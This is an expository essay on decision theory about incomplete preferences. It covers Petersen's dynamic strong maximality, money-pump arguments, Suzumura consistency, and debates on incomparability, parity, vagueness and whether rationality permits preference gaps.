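Thornley proved that his policy never makes an agent choose against its preferences in decision trees with two choices in a row. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposes a related rule, dynamic strong maximality (DSM), and proves theorems about it for finite trees of any size. Petersen was responding to Wentworth and Lorell's argument that preference gaps make an agent play dominated strategies. DSM starts from a weak condition on preferences and a rule for choosing from a single menu, then adds a tie-breaker that depends on earlier menus.

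### Suzumura consistency

Petersen assumes only that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. The economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced this condition in 1976. It requires that no cycle of weak preferences contain a strict preference. In symbols, if X₁ ≿ X₂, X₂ ≿ X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁. Transitivity also requires that X₁ ≿ Xₙ, which rules out a preferential gap between X₁ and Xₙ.

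In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Richard Bradley (2015) argues that this extra demand is unreasonable once preferences can be incomplete. He imagines a teacher who can only score her students within a range.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

If two students' ranges overlap, the teacher treats them as level in that subject. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and the two are level in English. Bob and Carol are each clearly better than the other at one subject, so she ranks them equally. Ann and Carol are level in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks she may do so but doesn't have to, since she can't tell the two apart in either subject.

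Preferences are Suzumura consistent exactly when one can extend them to a complete and transitive ranking without changing any existing preference or indifference. For complete preferences, the condition amounts to transitivity, so the dean's candidate violates it.

### Strong maximality

Suppose the teacher has one prize to give. Maximality lets her give it to Ann or Carol, because she ranks nobody above either of them, but not to Bob, because she ranks Ann above him. Bradley objects that if she ranks Bob and Carol equally, either both should be eligible or neither should.

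He therefore proposes strong maximality. Under this rule, an agent may choose an option if and only if it strictly prefers nothing on the menu to that option or to any option linked to it by a chain of indifferences within the menu. To apply the rule, the agent crosses off every option that is worse than another, then every option it ranks equally with one it has crossed off, and repeats the second step until nothing changes. The teacher crosses off Bob, who ranks below Ann, then Carol, who ranks equally with Bob, and gives the prize to Ann.

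The example treats the tie between Bob and Carol as indifference, but by the sweetening test it looks like a preference gap. If Carol's maths range rose by a point, each student would still be clearly better at one subject and the teacher would still rank them equally. If the tie is a gap, strong maximality permits both Ann and Carol, just as maximality does. The two rules differ only when an agent is truly indifferent between some options and its preferences violate transitivity.

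Bradley proves that the rules agree whenever preferences are transitive, so they permit the same choices among the six options in the two-scale example. He also proves that strong maximality permits at least one option from every finite menu if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between Y and Z and between Z and X. These preferences violate Suzumura consistency, and the agent has to cross off Y because of X, Z because of Y, and finally X because of Z, which leaves no permitted option.

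### The two conditions of DSM

Strong maximality doesn't stop the single-souring pump on its own, because at node 2 only B and A− remain and the agent may take either. Under dynamic strong maximality (DSM), the agent applies strong maximality to whole plans and also considers which plans were acceptable earlier.

Let M(n) be the set of plans that strong maximality permits from the full menu of plans available at node n. DSM permits a plan p at node n if and only if:

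- (a) p is in M(n), and
- (b) there is no other plan q in M(n) such that, at some earlier node m, q was in M(m) and p was not.

The agent discards any currently acceptable plan that was unacceptable at an earlier node where another currently acceptable plan was acceptable.

Petersen's summary describes condition (b) as excluding plans that another acceptable plan "strictly dominated" earlier. That wording is slightly misleading if it suggests a direct comparison between the two plans. In the single-souring pump, the plan that dominated A− was A, which is no longer available at node 2, and B never dominated A−. A− fails condition (b) because it was unacceptable at node 1, where B was acceptable.

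| Node | Available | Strong maximality permits | DSM permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, A− | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | B, A− | B, A− | B |

In the dual-souring pump, DSM similarly requires the agent to take B at node 2 and A at node 3. It also prevents the missed gain in the single-sweetening pump. The options at the start are A, B and A+, so DSM rules out planning to keep A. The agent must make the first trade and may then keep B or trade it for A+.

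If strong maximality permits an option, it still permits that option as others drop out. Without chance events, condition (b) therefore keeps whichever remaining plans became acceptable earliest. This always leaves the agent something to choose. If it traded A for B, unexpectedly lost B and now has only A− and A−− left, DSM lets it take A−, whereas Thornley's original policy forbids both. DSM also never makes an agent choose against its preferences, because condition (b) only selects among plans that already satisfy condition (a).

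*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* judges agents by two standards. An agent is unexploitable if it is immune to forcing money pumps. Petersen defines these as pumps in which the agent's preferences compel it to take every losing step. An agent is opportunistic if it is immune to non-forcing pumps, in which its preferences permit a sure loss or a missed sure gain. An invulnerable agent meets both standards, though any opportunistic agent is also unexploitable. The paper applies these standards to different ways of choosing in six propositions.

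| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Chance events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopically, by strong maximality | None | The agent is unexploitable |
| 2 | Naively, by DSM | None | The same plans are acceptable before and after each move |
| 3 | Naively, by DSM | Only those whose probabilities do not depend on the agent's plans | As in proposition 2 |
| 4 | By backward induction with splitting, using strong maximality | None needed for the counterexample | Opportunism is not guaranteed |
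| 5 | By backward induction with splitting, using DSM | None | The agent ends up with a strongly maximal option |
| 6 | By backward induction, using DSM | Including those whose probabilities depend on the agent's plans | As in proposition 2, for plans the agent would carry out |

### Trees without chance events

To prove proposition 1, suppose an agent's preferences compel it to trade X for Y, Y for Z, and Z for X−. It must then strictly prefer each option to the one before, and it also prefers X to X−. Together these preferences form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. If indifference or a gap in its preferences leaves the agent free to refuse at some step, the pump is not forcing. The result holds even if the agent has no foresight.

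Proposition 1 offers little practical protection, though. The myopic agent that accepts every trade across a gap can go from A to zero on both scales in twenty trades. It is still unexploitable in this sense, because its preferences never compelled it to make those trades.

Proposition 2 is much stronger. It concerns a naive agent, which picks an acceptable plan at each node without considering whether it will follow that plan later. If the agent moves from node 1 to node 2 as part of an acceptable plan, then any plan still available at node 2 is acceptable there if and only if it was acceptable at node 1.

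1. Suppose a plan p was acceptable at node 1 and is still available at node 2. The menu has only shrunk, so strong maximality still permits p. Condition (b) cannot exclude it either, because p was never unacceptable while another plan was acceptable. So p is acceptable at node 2.
2. Suppose p was unacceptable at node 1. The agent arrived at node 2 by following some acceptable plan q, and by the first half q is still acceptable. So q was acceptable at a node where p was not, and condition (b) excludes p.

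The same argument applies at every later node, so the agent can switch among acceptable plans as often as it likes and still end up with an option that strong maximality permitted from the opening menu. Every such option is also open to it at the start. The second half of the proof requires that the agent has not already made a mistake. If it has reached a branch that offers only A− and A−−, taking A− becomes acceptable, though it was not before.

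Since the proof uses only the agent's preferences between plans, it also covers gaps that come from unsettled beliefs. In Elga's case, the agent prefers accepting both bets to accepting neither, so DSM rules out a plan of refusing both. An agent that has refused bet 1 must then accept bet 2. Like Thornley's policy, though, DSM treats Sally's two situations differently.

Propositions 4 and 5 are about sophisticated agents that use the splitting procedure. Proposition 4 covers agents like the one described earlier, which prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. Backward induction eliminates Y, so the agent may take Z when it could have had Y.

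DSM avoids this because it still takes account of the full opening menu. Strong maximality permits only X from the menu of X, Y and Z, since X beats Y and Y beats Z. Z is therefore not permitted, even though Y is no longer available.

The proof of proposition 5 generalizes this. Let S be the set of options that strong maximality permits from the opening menu. Suzumura consistency guarantees that S isn't empty. The proof works backwards from the last nodes. At any node where the agent can still reach a member of S, that member passes condition (a), because fewer options now compete with it, and condition (b), because it has been acceptable since the start. Any option outside S fails condition (b), because the member of S was acceptable at the start and that option was not. So only members of S survive at such nodes. The first node is such a node, so the agent ends up with a member of S.

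### Probabilities that depend on the agent's plans

Chance events make the later propositions harder to prove because a plan must specify what the agent will do after each possible result. Petersen assumes that the agent values a plan by averaging over those results and weakly prefers one plan to another when the first does at least as well on every scale. Petersen also assumes that preferences between plans do not change as the agent moves through the tree.

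Proposition 3 also requires plan-independent probabilities, meaning that the chance of each result must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. In the following tree, the first event is outside the agent's control.

```
Event -- favorable --> Node 1 ----> A    (10, 10)
  |                      |
  |                      +--------> A-   (9, 9)
  |
  +---- unfavorable --> A--   (8, 8)
```

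If the event is the toss of a fair coin, the probabilities do not depend on the plan. Planning to take A at node 1 then averages 9 on both scales, and planning to take A− averages 8.5. The agent prefers to plan on A, and it will still prefer A when it gets to node 1. More generally, when the plan does not affect the probabilities, improving what the plan does after one result improves the whole plan. An acceptable plan therefore never includes a step that the agent would prefer to change when the time came.

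Now suppose that a forecaster decides the event by predicting what the agent would do at node 1. The forecaster is right nine times out of ten and lets the agent reach node 1 only if it expects the agent to take A−. Planning to take A− then has an average score of 8.9 (a 90 percent chance of 9 and a 10 percent chance of 8), compared with 8.2 for planning to take A. The naive agent plans to take A−, but if it reaches node 1 it prefers A and drops the plan. The plan that was acceptable at the start is no longer acceptable at node 1, so the result in proposition 3 fails.

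A sophisticated agent doesn't have this problem. It first works out that it would take A at node 1, so it never considers a plan to take A−. The only plan it would carry out is the one that averages 8.2, and that plan is acceptable both at the start and at node 1. This is why proposition 6 doesn't need to assume plan-independent probabilities. Petersen mentions a similar puzzle, Bryan Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus's Sequential Transparent Newcomb.

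But consistency does not guarantee a good result. The sophisticated agent would give up almost 0.7 points in advance to have option A removed from node 1. If the forecaster were perfect, this agent would get A−− for certain, while a resolute agent that could keep to a plan of taking A− would get A− for certain. Proposition 6 therefore shows only that the sophisticated agent does well among the plans it would carry out, and such an agent can still miss a sure gain. This doesn't count against incomplete preferences in particular, because the example has no gaps and an agent with complete preferences that chooses in the same way misses the same gain.

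Gaps create a different difficulty when there are chance events. Suppose a fair coin toss replaces the agent's first choice in the dual-souring tree. Heads leads to a choice between A and B−, and tails leads to a choice between A− and B.

| After heads | After tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 12, 8 |
| A | A− | 9.5, 9.5 |
| B− | B | 13.5, 5.5 |
| B− | A− | 11, 7 |

DSM rules out the plan of taking B− after heads and A− after tails, because the agent would do better on both scales by taking A after heads and B after tails. It permits the other three plans. One of these includes taking B− after heads and another includes taking A− after tails, so DSM permits each of these choices on its own. An agent that picks a new plan at each node may therefore make exactly the choices in the forbidden plan.

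No single run leaves the agent with something worse than it could have had once the coin landed. But over many runs, the agent would average 11 and 7 when it could have averaged 12 and 8. Jaffray's selves faced the same problem when each made a move that belonged to some undominated plan. To avoid it, the agent has to remember which plan it adopted, not just which plans were acceptable. So when there are chance events, a result about acceptable plans fully protects the agent only if the agent keeps to one of those plans. Resolute agents do that by definition, so Petersen gives no separate proof for them.

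### Why an agent might still have to pay a fee

An agent that follows DSM avoids paying in the Precaution Money Pump. Strong maximality permits only A and B from the opening menu, so the agent refuses A− and A−−. It may then accept B at node 3. If it refuses B, it must take A over B− at node 4, because A was acceptable at the start and B− was not.

Gustafsson argues that a rational agent with a gap between A and B must pay the fee at node 1. This does not contradict Petersen's theorems, because the two use "forcing" differently. Petersen calls a pump forcing if the agent's *preferences* compel every losing step. The agent's preferences do not compel it to accept A− at node 1, since it prefers A and can get A by refusing every offer. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if *rationality* requires every step, and he derives that requirement from the agent's preferences together with precaution.

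Following DSM as a habit therefore doesn't answer Gustafsson, and neither does following Thornley's policy. Petersen proves that agents who follow DSM are safe in such trees, but this doesn't show that rationality requires them to follow it.

The theorems do refute the simpler argument that an agent with preferential gaps is bound to choose dominated options. Such an agent can avoid them by following DSM while keeping its gaps.

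### Infinite trees, changing preferences and surprises

The theorems apply only to finite trees. If an agent could name any whole number and receive A with that many points added, every option would be worse than some other option, and strong maximality would permit none of them. This is a problem for agents with complete preferences too, so it gives no reason to prefer completeness.

In reply to Wentworth's complaint about small decision trees, Petersen pointed out that the theorems make no assumption about how large or complex the tree is. In practice, though, an agent that follows DSM has to work out which plans are acceptable, and twenty successive yes-or-no choices can lead to more than a million outcomes. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) offers some help for agents with imprecise probabilities that want to find every acceptable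 strategy in a large tree. Backward induction finds these strategies correctly if the agent uses maximality, or if it accepts any option that is best on at least one probability in its range. It does not work for maximin, which judges options by their worst case.

Assuming stable preferences is a more serious restriction for agents with gaps. Suppose an agent trades A for B in the single-souring pump and then settles on the second scale. It now prefers A− (9) to B (6), so condition (a) excludes B, and the agent pays the fee. DSM can't prevent this because it never requires a choice against the agent's current preferences. An agent with complete preferences would also lose if it switched from the first scale to the second. But it is ordinary to settle a question one had left open, and an agent with gaps has more of these questions.

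The agent also has to be aware of the tree's structure. If it is uncertain which of several trees it faces, it can treat the uncertainty as a chance event. If it hasn't thought of a possibility, it may choose A over B and then discover that B would have led to A+. Petersen points out that an agent indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake, so the mistake comes from the agent's limited awareness rather than its incomplete preferences.

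That reply fails for some intransitive preferences. The earlier agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, with a gap between X and Z. Suppose it believes that its only options are X and Z, and takes Z. It then discovers that it can swap Z for Y, and does so, although it could have had X, which it prefers to Y. With transitive preferences it would have taken X at the start. Petersen therefore assumes transitivity when dealing with such surprises. Suzumura consistency is enough if the agent knows its decision tree, but if it doesn't, it is more exposed than it would be with transitive preferences.

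Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, deals with transitive preferences from the start. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, many people accept both Robert Aumann's view that completeness is not a compelling requirement and the view that rational choices must be consistent over time. These views can conflict even in mundane problems where preferences never change. Petersen looks for the most permissive choice rule based on an agent's incomplete preferences.

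Agents with cyclic preferences need a different rule, because strong maximality may leave them no option at all. *Bracketing Cluelessness* discusses such a case. It considers agents that cannot tell whether an act's consequences are better or worse overall, and theories of "bracketing" that tell them how to choose anyway. These theories can rank prospects in cycles, so critics object that they recommend giving up value for nothing over a series of choices. The paper's answer resembles Petersen's in that it keeps the theories' verdicts on single choices and changes how they extend to sequences.

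### What DSM gives up

DSM forbids choosing A− at node 2 of the single-souring pump because of how A−, B and A compared earlier, even though A is no longer available. DSM therefore violates decision-tree separability if it is a requirement of rationality, but not if it is only a habit. The same is true of Thornley's policy.

*Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) studies a closely related condition, adapted from a concept Reinhard Selten introduced in game theory. A way of choosing is subtree perfect if its solution to a tree never depends on any larger tree containing that tree. According to the paper, this excludes counterfactual reasoning, which some philosophers will find attractive, and allows efficient methods such as backward induction. DSM is not subtree perfect. An agent that starts with a choice between A− and B may take either, but an agent that reaches the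 same choice by giving up A may take only B. Backward induction can still find the strategies that maximality permits, so the loss of efficiency is smaller than this failure suggests.

Hammond's theorem also shows what DSM gives up. By proposition 2, a DSM agent in a tree without chance events may end up with exactly the options that strong maximality permits in a direct choice among all the tree's outcomes. Two such trees with the same outcomes therefore permit the same results, as Hammond's consequentialism requires. However, Hammond also applies this requirement to continuation trees, the parts of a tree that remain after the agent has moved. DSM avoids his conclusion that preferences must be complete because it meets the requirement for whole trees but not for their continuations, where the permitted results also depend on what the agent has passed up.

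### A simpler agent with complete preferences

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* asked why anyone would build an agent that needs such a rule. An agent with complete preferences could do whatever a DSM agent does in a given tree, and it would be simpler because it wouldn't have to keep track of which plans used to be acceptable. Suzumura consistency guarantees that a suitable complete ranking exists. In the six-option example, an agent with any of the fifteen rankings without ties would avoid a loss in the single-souring, dual-souring and precaution pumps.

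Petersen answers that no complete ranking predicts what the agent might do on *every* menu. Given A+, A and B, an agent with gaps may take A+ or B. A complete ranking can match this by treating A+ and B as equally good. But then it must place B+, a sweetening of B with scores of 15 and 7, above A+. It therefore predicts that the agent will always take B+ from a menu of A+, B and B+, but the agent may still take A+.

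The commenter accepted that gaps can improve predictions but still saw no reason to build them in. For someone who only wants an agent that avoids dominated options, this seems right, because completeness achieves the same result with less machinery. The objection has much less force if the designer wants the gaps themselves, for instance so that small rewards won't sway the agent between A options and B options. (Wentworth doubts that the gaps would still show in an agent's behavior once it had settled on a plan, a worry that Petersen calls "trammelling" and largely rejects.)

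## Whether rationality permits preference gaps

Rules such as dynamic strong maximality let an agent keep its preference gaps without losing by them, but they don't show that it is reasonable to have the gaps. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern utility theory in the 1940s, thought it very dubious that completeness was an appropriate idealization. Robert Aumann went further in 1962, writing that completeness, like other axioms, misdescribes real life, but that unlike them it is hard to accept "even from the normative viewpoint". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) quote both remarks in *Consequences of comparability* before arguing, against almost everyone, that all agents have complete preferences.

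Gustafsson describes an example from Aumann in which someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is the likely prize, but prefers the lottery when tea is. In between, there may be a range of probabilities, say from a 40 to a 60 percent chance of tea, where the person prefers neither, rather than an exact point where the preference switches. They can't be indifferent throughout the range, because they would rather have a 60 percent chance of tea than a 40 percent chance.

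### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument against completeness has the same structure. According to *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022), Ronald de Sousa introduced it in 1974 as an argument about preferences, and Joseph Raz made the most influential case for a version about value. Ruth Chang's example, based on Raz's, compares a career as a clarinettist with one as a lawyer. The version about preferences runs as follows.

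1. Someone prefers neither career to the other.
2. They prefer the clarinet career with an extra ten dollars in salary to the original clarinet career.
3. They do not prefer the improved clarinet career to the law career.
4. If they were indifferent between the two original careers, they would have to prefer the improved clarinet career to the law career.
5. So they are not indifferent, and they have a preference gap.
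6. Nothing about these attitudes seems irrational, so rationality permits gaps.

The lack of preference in step 1 seems reasonable because each career is better in some respects, and any way of weighing those respects against each other seems arbitrary. Derek Parfit made a similar point about painful ordeals. He thought that when one ordeal is much longer and the other much more intense, there is no precise truth about whether one is worse or by how much.

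Step 4 depends on transitivity. Someone who is sure of completeness could accept the first three steps and conclude that the person is indifferent between the law career and each of the clarinet careers, despite preferring one clarinet career to the other. That would violate transitivity, so the argument supports gaps only for someone who trusts transitivity more than completeness. Gustafsson cannot respond this way, because his money pump for transitivity targets this pattern. He has to say that the person's attitudes are irrational or that steps 1 to 3 misdescribe them.

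The pattern also causes more trouble for choice if it consists of indifferences rather than gaps. Strong maximality, the rule that underlies dynamic strong maximality, then permits none of the three careers, because one preference and two indifferences in a circle violate Suzumura consistency. If the person has gaps instead, the rule permits both the law career and the improved clarinet career. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) similarly concludes that a wider family of arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably does so only if the underlying relation is complete.

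### Incomparable, on a par or vaguely ranked

Philosophers who find the career example convincing still disagree about how the two careers compare in value. On Raz's reading they are incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses that word for cases where no positive value relation holds, meaning a relation such as "better than" that specifies how two things compare. (It reserves "incommensurable" for the lack of a common scale of units, though other writers, including Raz, use the two words interchangeably.)

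Chang thinks that the careers stand in a fourth positive relation, being "on a par". In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) argues that no bearers of value are incomparable, because things can compare in more ways than people usually suppose. This helps anyone who believes that only a comparison of the options can justify a choice, since parity is itself a comparison.

But accepting parity may mean giving up the transitivity of "at least as good as". Suppose that options on a par count as at least as good as each other. The original clarinet career is then at least as good as the law career, and the law career is at least as good as the improved clarinet career, but the original clarinet career is not at least as good as the improved one. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that those who want comparisons to justify choices need not give up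 transitivity.

Chang and Raz agree that neither career is better and that the careers are not equally good. John Broome instead thinks that in such cases it is merely vague which career is better, much as it may be vague whether someone is bald. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument cannot distinguish such vagueness from strict incomparability, since a small raise may also fail to settle a vague comparison.

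Broome also argues that vagueness excludes incomparability. As the clarinettist's salary rises, the clarinet career eventually becomes clearly better. If the two careers were incomparable at first, there would presumably be a vague boundary between the salaries at which they are incomparable and those at which the clarinet career is better. At a borderline salary, the law career is not better, and it is not definitely false that the clarinet career is better. Broome's "collapsing principle" implies that in that case the clarinet career is better. The salary is therefore not borderline, so the boundary is sharp, which is hard to believe.

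Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds the collapsing principle dubious. Dorr and colleagues, who also reject incomparability, think it is false. In their counterexample, a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is not yet definite whether the crown is part of the statue. Suppose the original bronze weighs 100 kilograms and the crown weighs 5. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would therefore weigh more than 100 kilograms but less than 105, which is impossible because it includes either the whole crown or none of it.

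Without the collapsing principle, vagueness could still explain the career case, but it doesn't rule out incomparability. Whether rational preferences can be incomplete is also partly separate from whether options can be incomparable. According to Dorr and colleagues, Broome himself seems willing to accept that rational preferences can be incomplete.

### Hidden rankings

A defender of completeness can say that the person in the example has a ranking but doesn't know it. Dorr and colleagues suggest that we mistake not knowing a preference for not having one. This is sometimes plausible. A person who takes the law job and misses playing every day may discover that they preferred music all along, though it is often just as plausible that they have only now formed the preference.

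Ignorance also doesn't obviously explain why small improvements make no difference. Suppose the agent in the two-scale example has a complete ranking, given by one of the two scales, but thinks each scale equally likely to be the right one. If it averages the two, A (10, 10) and B (14, 6) both score 10, so it should choose A+ over B for the one extra point. The extra point would make no difference only if the agent lacked precise probabilities for which scale is right, and that reintroduces the gaps that come from imprecise beliefs.

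A person unmoved by a ten-dollar raise might be close to a tie and unable to tell which option they prefer. That explanation is harder to believe if a much larger raise also leaves them unmoved. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* considers a challenge to the small-improvement argument, then discusses "huge-improvement" versions, which it describes as seemingly more promising.

Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different objection in 2010. They argued that the two main premises of the small-improvement argument conflict, so one should not accept both, even if each looks reasonable on its own. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one of the premises removes the conflict.

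### Complete but indeterminate preferences

According to another reply, the hesitation is real and there is no hidden ranking to discover. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, gives two interpretations of a person who doesn't want to judge either career at least as preferred as the other. Their preferences may be incomplete, or complete but *indeterminate*. In the second case, the person prefers one career or is indifferent, but there is no fact about which.

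Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences, but works if rationality requires preferences to be complete and permits them to be indeterminate. To see why, suppose an agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but does not weakly prefer X to Z.

- If gaps are permissible, the agent may have a gap between X and Z. Its preferences then never push it from X to Z, and the pump for transitivity needs such a push.
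- If the agent's preferences are complete, it must strictly prefer Z to X. This closes a circle, which a money pump can exploit.
- If it is indeterminate how the agent ranks X and Z, there are several ways to settle the matter. On some of them the agent weakly prefers X to Z and satisfies transitivity. On the others it prefers Z to X and is open to the pump. On no way of settling the matter does it violate transitivity and escape.

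The distinction also matters for the pumps against gaps. Suppose the agent in the two-scale example has complete preferences, but it is indeterminate whether they follow the first scale or the second. If the agent makes both trades in the single-souring pump, it has definitely gone against its preferences. On the first scale, its mistake was trading B (14) for A− (9), and on the second, it was trading A (10) for B (6). An agent with a gap goes against no preference in either trade, so Gustafsson needed further principles to fault its conduct.

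In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent with indeterminate preferences should definitely refuse to pay the fee, because refusing is better on either scale. So the argument that an agent with preference gaps must pay does not apply to an agent whose preferences are only indeterminate.

If Gustafsson is right, rationality may demand less of the would-be clarinettist than it first seems. They can go on hesitating as long as their hesitation reflects indeterminate preferences rather than a preference gap. But indeterminate preferences give them little help in choosing. If they must pick a career today, they learn only that certain *combinations* of choices would definitely include a mistake.

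### An argument from ordinary language

Dorr and colleagues deny that there are any preference gaps, even in irrational agents. They start from a general principle they call Comparability: if two things can each be assessed for some quality, such as beauty or usefulness, then one has at least as much of it as the other.

Their evidence is a set of inferences that speakers treat as valid. For example, we readily infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's paper is better. If the papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The inference doesn't merely reflect how people hear "not", since nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

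Opponents could say that in comparing the two papers we assume they are comparable. Dorr and colleagues reply that ordinary speech gives no evidence of this assumption. A teacher can say that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, Taylor will get only an A− for the course, and nobody would object that the papers might not be comparable. Dorr and colleagues explain apparent cases of incomparability as vagueness. When we say that one thing is *not* at least as good as another, we are often entitled to say only that it is not *definitely* at least as good.

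Extending the argument to preferences requires one more premise, that a person prefers X to Y exactly when they like X more than Y. It sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it. In Irish, Mandarin, Hindi and Finnish, the natural way to say that someone prefers tea to coffee uses an explicit comparative. Since "like more" obeys Comparability, anyone who has some preferences about each of two things must prefer one of them or be indifferent between them.

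The same reasoning also implies that nobody could have intransitive preferences, because "like more" is transitive. The dean's candidate, who prefers each contract to the next in a circle, would be impossible. Dorr and colleagues note that most theorists would deny this too. They conclude that anyone who finds it incredible that everyone's preferences are complete should dispute the link between preferring and liking more, not Comparability. If both the link and Comparability hold, nobody can have the incomplete or intransitive preferences that money-pump arguments are meant to show are irrational.

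Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, defend the possibility of incomparable values against another set of arguments. These rest on Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. This seemingly harmless principle threatens incomparability. Suppose that A is just good enough to count as good, that A− is not, and that B is incomparable with both. If B is good, it is better than A−. If B is not good, A is better than B. Either way, B is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the supposition.

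A decision theorist can also accept everything Dorr and colleagues say about ordinary language and define a technical relation that has gaps. Dorr and colleagues allow technical relations that break their principle. Logicians, for example, sometimes call one proposition "at least as strong as" another when the first entails the second, and in many pairs neither proposition entails the other. A theorist could likewise define X ≿ Y to mean that X scores at least as high as Y on every scale the agent cares about. The six options in the two-scale example then have gaps by definition, and one can still ask whether an agent that chooses by that relation is irrational. The linguistic argument doesn't answer that question, because it shows at most that the relation needs a name other than "preference".

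### Rankings in the mind and patterns of choice

Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank options when one compares them, so someone who has never thought about a career in beekeeping need not have a preference gap between beekeeping and law. He finds a similar idea in von Neumann and Morgenstern, for whom completeness requires only that a person can tell which of any two alternatives they prefer when presented with both. The would-be clarinettist, however, has compared the careers, perhaps for months, and still does not rank them.

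Bradley calls it illegitimate to infer complete preferences from the fact that a person always chooses something, although the revealed-preference view seems to leave no room for gaps. Someone who takes a banana when an apple is available shows that their preferences permitted the banana, not that they excluded the apple. Explaining the choice may require mentioning something other than preference, such as how the options were presented or which fruit caught the person's eye.

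Even on a behavioral view, a wider pattern of choices can reveal a preference gap. Suppose an agent always chooses A+ over A but tosses a coin when choosing between B and either of them. By the sweetening test, the agent is not indifferent between A and B.

Dorr and colleagues doubt that any ordinary meaning of "prefer" is so closely tied to behavior, and they point out that philosophers of mind long ago gave up defining mental states in behavioral terms. They add that dispositions come in degrees, so a behavioral theory would do better to define preferring A to B as being *more* disposed to choose A. Comparability then implies that every agent is either more disposed to choose one option or equally disposed to choose either.

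This definition makes the coin-tossing agent's preferences complete by treating its gaps as equal dispositions to choose. The agent is equally disposed to choose A+ and B, and equally disposed to choose B and A, yet it always chooses A+ over A. If equal dispositions amount to indifference, its preferences violate transitivity. The agent's behavior hasn't changed, so the new definition gives no one a reason to change their mind about whether that behavior is rational.

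### What a loss can prove

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, separates two steps in the classic argument against cyclic preferences. The first is that an agent with such preferences can be exploited, and the second is that being exploitable makes the agent irrational. Critics have disputed both. So even if an agent with preference gaps had to lose money, we would still need an argument that the loss showed irrationality.

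A money-pump argument might prove only that preference gaps can cost an agent money. The agent would then have a practical reason to get rid of the gaps, but only if it expected to meet exploiters. And a practical reason to change a preference does not show that the preference is irrational. If a city taxed people for preferring opera to football, opera lovers would have a reason to change their tastes, but those tastes would be no less rational than before.

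Gustafsson's argument works only if the loss is evidence of a fault in the agent. He sees no special relationship between money and rationality, and an agent that doesn't care about money can give it away without being irrational. The agent must therefore end up with something worse by its own standards. A tax on opera leaves opera lovers worse off without showing any fault in them, because it is imposed from outside and could just as well have fallen on football. The agent in a money pump brings the loss on itself, which suggests that something about it is working against its own ends.

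However, the loss doesn't show what that something is. With circular preferences, one can find the fault without an exploiter, because each of the dean's three contracts is ranked below another.

An agent with preference gaps has no such trouble in a single choice. Its preferences look faulty only over a series of choices, unless some other argument shows a fault. One candidate is the puzzle about choice under uncertainty that leads Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, to ask whether rationality requires completeness. Even in a series, an agent that chooses by dynamic strong maximality avoids the loss. To blame the preferences, Gustafsson has to show that rationality doesn't require that rule, and he has to defend precaution. A loss in his money pump is therefore only as strong a piece of evidence against the preferences as his case for those two claims.

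Gustafsson's argument also has to be weighed against the career example. Someone who is confident that the would-be clarinettist is not irrational can treat the example as evidence against one of his premises. The natural candidate is Precaution, because it requires an undecided agent to pay a fee that the agent would refuse however it made up its mind. Someone who is confident of all the premises can instead say that the clarinettist's preferences are indeterminate. The example fits that description about as well as it fits a preference gap, so it cannot refute completeness on its own. But a defender of completeness who relies on this description has to accept that a person can have complete preferences and still be unable to say which career they prefer.

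## Dominance arguments against gaps in risky choices

Money pumps need a series of choices, and an agent with preference gaps can avoid losing by following a rule such as dynamic strong maximality. Another argument against gaps needs only one choice between lotteries. Suppose the two-scale example also includes an option D (6, 14), which mirrors B (14, 6). A coin toss between B and D averages 10 on both scales, so an agent that compares lotteries by their average scores prefers the toss to A− (9, 9). But the toss will leave it with either B or D, and it prefers neither to A−.

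This preference violates negative dominance, the principle that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, introduces the principle with the example of a consumer who can enter a lottery and either gain four apples and lose two oranges, or gain four oranges and lose two apples. On average this is a gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would accept. But the consumer will get only one of the two outcomes, and prefers neither to the fruit they already have.

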